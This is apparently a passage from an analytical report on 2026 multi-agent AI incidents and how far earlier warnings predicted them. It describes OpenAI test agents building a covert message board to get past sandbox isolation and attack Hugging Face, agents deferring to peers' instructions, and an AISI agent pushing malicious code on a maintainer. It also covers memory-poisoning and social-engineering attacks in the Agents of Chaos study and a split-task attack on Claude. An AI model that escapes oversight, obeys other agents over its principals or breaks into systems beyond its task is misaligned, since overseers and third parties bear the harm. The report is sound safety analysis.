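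OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to subagents and to exchange messages through an official tool. It believes the unofficial messaging began when agents generalised from this training to situations where they had no such tool. According to Anderson, the company also makes a stronger claim, that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they defer to one another.

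OpenAI is more cautious about deference in its own post. It reports that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and that it is building training tasks to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. The deference could plausibly be linked to subagent training, because a subagent earns reward by carrying out what another agent asks, and an assignment on the board looked much like one from an orchestrator. One researcher made a similar suggestion to Wijk and colleagues, but the question was outside the scope of their investigation.

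If the explanation is right, this surprise came from training for cooperation, whereas the surprises in hide-and-seek came from competition. An operator who looked for surprises only in agents trained against rivals would miss it.

#### Was there an arms race?

The agents adapted through two of the channels described earlier. Reinforcement learning changed the models in May and June, while the first board existed. The July test did not update the weights, so the agents adapted through what they read. The board served as a shared memory that outlasted any single agent.

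The agents and OpenAI went through at least one round of move and countermove. Staff closed one route and wiped the board, and within two days the agents had found another route and built a new board. This partly resembles the seekers' response to a locked ramp, but staff had not set out to remove the board, and the agents, whose weights were fixed, got past the repairs by searching rather than by practising over millions of games. When Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, some of those still running noticed they had lost access and waited. Most of the leading agents had stopped early the day before, probably because something outside the group ended their runs.

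Within the group, the agents mostly helped each other, and solving one problem often created the next, as Leibo and colleagues would expect. For example, an open board made impersonation possible, which led to signatures. The agents' most elaborate efforts were aimed at an imaginary scorer that never responded, so nothing was adapting to them. In the terms used for games, the incident was mainly a very large attempt at a specification exploit. It didn't improve any scores because the agents had misunderstood the scoring.

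#### What remains unknown

This incident combined impossible tasks, persistent models, missing safeguards, training in collaboration and a shared board. OpenAI has measured the effect of restoring some of the safeguards, but it hasn't published a test that separates the effects of the other factors.

Outsiders can't easily run tests on the research model because OpenAI has locked away its weights, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. They also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although Sol was one of the models under investigation. They found that these copies made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they warn that this may have made the group of agents look more impressive or better coordinated than it was.

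### Contact between runs at the UK AI Security Institute

A smaller case came to light on 28 July, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running seven models on two simulated computer networks. It had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity and deliberately allowed internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, these could reach real people without having to escape.

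AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. Anderson identifies the agents as instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The agents had fixed weights and influenced one another only through material left on a public website. A later agent could start with an account that an earlier one had set up, so material accumulated across runs that AISI had treated as separate. AISI doesn't describe agents responding to each other's strategies, but one agent had a short exchange of this kind with a person. A maintainer of an open-source project questioned malicious code that the agent had submitted, the agent changed its approach, and the maintainer still refused the code.

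Anderson regards this case as less extreme than OpenAI's, and takes it as a sign that models from more than one company may form such contacts. Anderson adds that Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, and that confirming this would help show where the behaviour comes from. A much simpler explanation is that an agent looking for help online will tend to find whatever is publicly posted about its task, and doesn't need any special disposition towards other agents to use it.

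AISI reports that agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, while the other five models had none in 44. These figures cover unsanctioned actions of every kind, and AISI doesn't say how many runs involved contact between agents. Runs that share accounts are also not independent. If one agent took unsanctioned action and what it left behind led three others to do so too, the count would include four cases with a single origin.

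Some of the prompts contained a mistake that made the task look unsolvable within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the misconduct, as impossible tasks did at OpenAI, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

### Two weeks of *Agents of Chaos*

In both of those cases, investigators had to reconstruct what agents had done while nobody was watching closely. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by contrast, was a planned study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a small group of language-model agents for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents had their own email accounts, file storage, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord, and they could run programs. The study reports eleven cases in which something went wrong.

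The people adapting to the agents were mostly the researchers. One agent refused to give a stranger a Social Security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email, number included, when the stranger asked for that. This was a short exchange of strategy and counter-strategy in which only the person learned. As in the attack on KataGo, a patient opponent found an elementary blind spot, though the person needed only a few messages and the KataGo attacker needed a long training run.

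Some failures involved more than one agent. A researcher persuaded one agent to keep its rules of conduct in an online document that the researcher could edit, and later changed the rules. The agent then tried to shut down other agents. It also shared the document with another agent, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too. In a different case, two agents relayed each other's messages for more than a week, using computing resources without achieving anything.

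These agents could adapt through their conversations and stored notes. The notes turned out to be a weakness, because anyone who could write to an agent's memory could redirect the agent. There is little sign that the agents developed better defences as the attacks continued. Two weeks may have been too short for that, and nothing in the set-up rewarded them for defending themselves better.

The study is good evidence that such failures are possible with real tools. It can't show how often they occur, because the researchers tried to cause failures and then selected representative ones to describe. It also didn't include agents working alone as a baseline.

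### Moltbook

Unlike the other cases, Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, seemed to have a very large population of agents that nobody was directing. Agents could post, comment and vote, while humans were only supposed to read. Within days, people were sharing posts in which agents founded a religion, discussed their own consciousness and proposed private languages. Many readers took these posts as signs that the agents were developing a culture on their own.

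It soon became unclear how many of the site's authors were agents. The security company Wiz found that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, and that the site could not check whether an account was run by an AI system. A person could write a post directly or tell an agent what to write.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish posts that agents made on their own from those that people prompted. Many of the agents ran on software that activated them at regular intervals, so they tended to post regularly unless a person intervened. The study traced six of the forum's famous episodes and found that none had started with an account that was clearly acting on its own. It also found that four accounts, apparently automated spam, had written about a third of all comments. The timing test is indirect because an owner can also shape an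 agent's posts through instructions given in advance, which don't disrupt the regular timing. Missing that influence would make the forum look more autonomous than it was, so it can't explain why the study found no clearly autonomous origin for the six episodes.

Even the genuine agents seem to have learned little from one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents' writing hardly moved towards that of the agents they interacted with, or towards what the forum rewarded with votes. No agents gained lasting influence either, which the study attributes to the lack of a shared social memory.

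Agents on Moltbook interacted a lot but adapted little, and there is no known sequence of strategy and counter-strategy among them. A comparison with OpenAI's message board suggests why. The agents on that board were stuck on similar problems, so a message could contain something they urgently needed. Agents on Moltbook had no particular use for each other's thoughts on topics such as consciousness. The size of a population probably matters less for adaptation than whether its members have a reason to act on what they read.

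### What the incidents leave out

Moltbook became famous in its first week, when most people saw only its strangest posts. Incident reports are biased in the same way, though less obviously. Companies rarely publish accounts of agents that ran without trouble, so, as with the game record, there is no count of uneventful runs from which to calculate an incident rate.

Selective publication can badly distort how often multi-agent runs appear to go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of large runs go seriously wrong, and that operators publish 80% of those but only 2% of the rest. For every 100 runs, readers would see on average 0.8 reports of trouble and about 2 reports of success, so trouble would make up 29% of published reports but only 1% of runs. Published reports can also understate trouble, because operators may not notice an incident or may decide not to disclose it. OpenAI's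 agents had used their first board for nearly two months before it was wiped, and the people who wiped it didn't realise what it was.

Companies can fill in part of the missing count from their own records. Anthropic had found four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. It then scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

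This is reassuring about severe incidents at one company, but it doesn't give a rate for groups of agents. Anthropic was looking for harm above a certain severity, and most surprises in games would have fallen far below that threshold. All four incidents also came from one outside partner's tests, which had the same mistaken connection to the internet. Dividing four by 9.2 million would average those tests with conditions where the risk was presumably much lower.

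Some large multi-agent runs have had no reported trouble. The 10,000 agents in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI exchanged far more messages than the agents on the Hugging Face board, and they are known for a proof. The problem was still open, so the agents had no assurance that they could solve it. Anthropic's 45 bug-hunting agents also shared a forum and produced a useful list of software flaws. These cases count against the idea that putting many capable agents together on a very hard problem is enough to cause an attack.

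These observations don't show which difference mattered. OpenAI gave the mathematics agents an approved way to communicate and a stored copy of the internet, so they had less reason to look for other ways to communicate or get online. The run also took place in September, after the company had tightened its monitoring and begun training models to stop safely when a task is broken. In addition, the report of the successful proof was not an audit of how every agent behaved.

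Nearly all the detailed evidence of serious misconduct in this section comes from security tests, in which developers ask agents to break into systems and run them without protections that customers' agents would have. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Reid and colleagues found that few businesses connect their agents on purpose. Ordinary use has therefore given groups of agents few chances to go wrong so far, and a short list of incidents from it would be weak evidence of safety.

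## How far the surprises had been predicted

OpenAI did not expect the agents in its July security test to be in contact with one another. About five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face became public, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviewed it and two other incidents and concluded that "none of this was unanticipated." Both can be right, because OpenAI's staff were thinking about a particular system and Anderson was writing about a kind of behaviour.

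A prediction can be right about some aspects of an event and wrong about others, or leave them out. A householder who worries about burglars has predicted a class of event. Predicting the specific instance would mean knowing that the burglar will come through the bathroom skylight. The timing (next Tuesday) and the severity (only the television is stolen) are separate predictions. When sceptics argue that researchers already expected the celebrated surprises, they mean that researchers had predicted the class of event.

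### Warnings before hide-and-seek

Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, three years before hide-and-seek. One of the five problems it describes is reward hacking, a form of specification exploit. Their example is a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so might switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through. They also suggested that reward hacking would become more common, because a more complicated agent with more possible strategies is more likely to have some improper route to its reward, just as a longer program is likely to have more bugs.

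This fits the hiders that ran away endlessly until OpenAI added a penalty. It fits box surfing less well, because that flaw was in the physics rather than the reward.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Lehman, Clune and colleagues released in March 2018, contains a closer precedent for box surfing. It collects stories from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures by keeping the best performers and varying them. Some of the creatures exploited errors in their simulated physics, as the box surfers later did. In another story, Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for speed in the early 1990s, hoping they would evolve interesting ways to walk or crawl. Instead, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, because falling counted as moving fast. Letting each creature topple before the measurement began removed this advantage.

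In a 1997 university competition, programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program, which had evolved its strategy, made moves extremely far from the squares already in play. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored copies of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the game.

Anyone who had read both works in 2018 could have predicted with some confidence that agents trained in a physics simulator would exploit its physics, but would have had no reason to expect them to use boxes to do it. Even Baker and colleagues, who knew the simulator far better, had expected ramp defence to be the agents' last strategy. Readers could not have predicted from either work when the next trick would appear, or that it would be harmless.

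The noughts and crosses story weakens the case that KataGo revealed a new kind of failure. Twenty-five years before the cyclic attack, a program had already won by steering its opponents into a situation they handled badly. But those opponents were entries in a class competition, and a limit on the size of the board would have prevented this. KataGo was far stronger than any human, and its weakness persisted through several attempts to train it away. Few people would have guessed that a program that strong could fail in the same way.

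### Warnings about groups of language-model agents

The equivalent warnings for language models are more recent. In February 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents acting together might develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". They cited five earlier works in support of this idea, the oldest from 2006.

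Anderson quotes this wording accurately, but only part of it matches what happened at Hugging Face. The agents did gain capabilities from one another, since they used exploits that others had posted. The part about goals fits less well, because most of the agents seem to have wanted clues about how a scorer worked, and that goal is easy to ascribe to each of them. Anderson also notes that the group never moved on to anything more ambitious.

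Anderson's other example is *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). In Anderson's summary, it warned of rogue swarms arising from misaligned objectives, social engineering by multiple agents, and decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. Anthropic disclosed a decomposition attack in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude to break a spying campaign into innocent-looking subtasks, then had other copies of Claude carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring missed the campaign when it arrived in pieces.

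Of Anderson's three incidents, this one matches a warning most closely, but it least resembles a surprise from a game, because human attackers chose the method and the agents followed instructions. In the remaining incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code. That is social engineering, though a single agent did the persuading in the exchange the institute describes.

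Hammond and colleagues' report was the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, so Anderson was assessing a warning that the foundation itself had published. The judgment may still be right, but an outside assessor might have paid more attention to what the warning left out. It gave no date beyond the expectation that advanced agents would soon interact, and it did not estimate how likely or severe the risks were. Hammond and colleagues wrote that working out the likelihood and severity would take new methods, including tests of groups of agents and studies of how well such tests match real deployments.

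### What 272 experts expected in late 2025

A large survey gives a better idea of how seriously specialists took these risks before the 2026 incidents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The results came out in June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face, so hindsight could not have influenced them.

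For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 109 said they knew about multi-agent risks, which included conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses.

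Multi-agent risks ranked outside the top five for expected severity. The top five were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. All the experts, whatever their specialism, also named up to three risks that worried them most, and multi-agent risks again fell outside the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. On average, the experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even with pragmatic mitigations.

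The categories overlap, so the ranking doesn't necessarily show that most specialists expected the wrong kinds of risk. "Dangerous capabilities" covers cyber-offence by AI systems that go wrong without any human attacker, which describes the break-in at Hugging Face reasonably well. Experts gave this category the highest chance of catastrophe, 21.5% under business as usual. One of them called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. An expert with this view could have been very worried about groups of agents and still have given the multi-agent category a low score.

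Some of the written comments came close to the later events. One expert feared that coordinated agents would divide up work and exploit vulnerabilities faster than people could intervene, but expected this only once AI reached human-level general ability. Another imagined 100 or 200 linked agents on several continents and thought nobody would know what they were doing. A third mentioned groups of agents coordinating cyberattacks and thought proper controls on deployed systems could deal with the problem. OpenAI had removed many such controls for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Saeri and colleagues published only three to five comments on each risk, so the comments don't show how common these views were.

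It is too early to check the experts' estimates of severity. A 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is about 2% a year if the rate is steady, so almost everybody expected no catastrophe within a year. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

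Predictions also change when others report them. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. The survey behind that figure would also have counted a $100 billion loss with no deaths as a catastrophe.

| Warning | Later event | Class | Specific instance | Timing | Severity |
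|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | Exploits in hide-and-seek, 2019 | Right | Not predicted | No date | No estimate |
| Lehman and colleagues, March 2018 | Box surfing, 2019, and the KataGo attacks, 2022 | Right, through earlier examples | Not predicted | No date | No estimate |
| Hammond and colleagues, February 2025 | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Right about shared capabilities, doubtful about shared goals | Not predicted | "Soon" | Left open |
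| *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025 | GTG-1002, disclosed November 2025 | Right | Close on the method | Anderson cites none | Anderson cites none |
| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, September to November 2025 | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Right in some comments | Not predicted | By late 2030 | At least a 5% chance of catastrophe, too early to check |

### How useful it is to know the class

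The sceptics are largely right about class, which is useful because an operator who knows that agents might collude can defend against many forms of collusion without listing them. For example, the operator could give each test agent its own copy of any service it needs, or read-only access to a shared one. Either measure would have prevented a message board made of folder names, even if nobody had thought of one. Limits on permissions work the same way, since an agent that can spend at most $100 can't lose more than that, whichever trick it falls for.

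The games also revealed less that was new, because earlier warnings would have led an informed reader in 2018 to expect exploits in hide-and-seek.

But some of the people who issued the later warnings had learned from games. The contributors to Hammond and colleagues' report include Lehman; Leibo and Hughes, who wrote about autocurricula; and Gleave, who worked on the attack on KataGo. One of the five works the report cites for its warning about groups is a 2020 multi-agent reinforcement learning experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which simple programs set prices against one another in a market game and learned to keep them high. Sceptics who say that researchers expected the 2026 incidents may therefore be relying in part on expectations that came from games.

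General defences can also fail when people overlook a particular opening. OpenAI had a general rule that every agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox, but it failed in the Hugging Face incident because the people applying it did not recognise that agents could communicate through a software repository. Someone has to either notice each opening or design the system so that everything is closed unless a person deliberately opens it. The second approach is safer but makes useful work harder. The agents needed the repository to install software, and OpenAI's mathematics agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem partly by exchanging messages.

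Test lists have the same problem. Suppose a system has 40 ways for one agent to leave a message for another, and the testers think of 36, or 90%, and block them all. An agent needs to find only one of the remaining four, and it can then tell the other agents. Training an opponent to search for weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, helps here because nobody needs to guess the flaw beforehand.

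The warnings also depended on other people to act on them, because most of the researchers who foresaw this class of behaviour were not running the systems. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues recommended testing groups of agents. Eighteen months later, Anderson found only two examples of such tests in system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. The examples were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

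### The risk of hindsight

A list of warnings can look prophetic just because it is long. Hammond and colleagues' overview of risks has 33 entries, including social dilemmas, deception, feedback loops, chaos and swarm attacks. If each had an independent 5% chance of producing a newsworthy incident in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^33, or about 82%. In most years, a commentator could then correctly say that researchers had predicted the latest incident, even if the list contained no insight.

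Many of the findings about language-model agents fit one of the 33 entries. Price-fixing by rival sellers belongs under markets, the overloaded job queue under social dilemmas, and the 18 agents that chose the same name for their work under homogeneity. This could reflect foresight or the breadth of the list. Finding out would require counting how many of the 33 have led to real incidents, which nobody seems to have done. Hammond and colleagues presented the list as a guide to what researchers should study and didn't claim that every item would happen.

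Researchers rarely write review articles about warnings that turn out to matter little. Anderson mentions one such warning in passing, that misaligned ideas could spread from agent to agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied this risk and found it easy to reduce for now. Anderson suspects that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. That could be true, but a warning that is compatible with both good and bad results is hard to disprove.

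Forecasters avoid this problem by stating a probability and a deadline. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose forecasters had been asked in late 2025 whether agents in a company's own test would break into another company by the end of 2026. If that happened, an answer of 60% would score 0.16 and an answer of 5% would score 0.90. An answer that it "could" happen couldn't be scored. A forecaster could do well on one question by luck, so the comparison needs many questions, including some about events that never happen.

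Anderson has made a prediction that could be graded this way: rogue groups of agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, partly because an agent with a large aim has more reason to recruit others. Anderson admits that the Hugging Face incident gives only mixed support, since that group kept to its modest aim. To make the prediction testable, Anderson would need to say what counts as ambitious, how often rogue groups should have more ambitious goals than their members, and by when.
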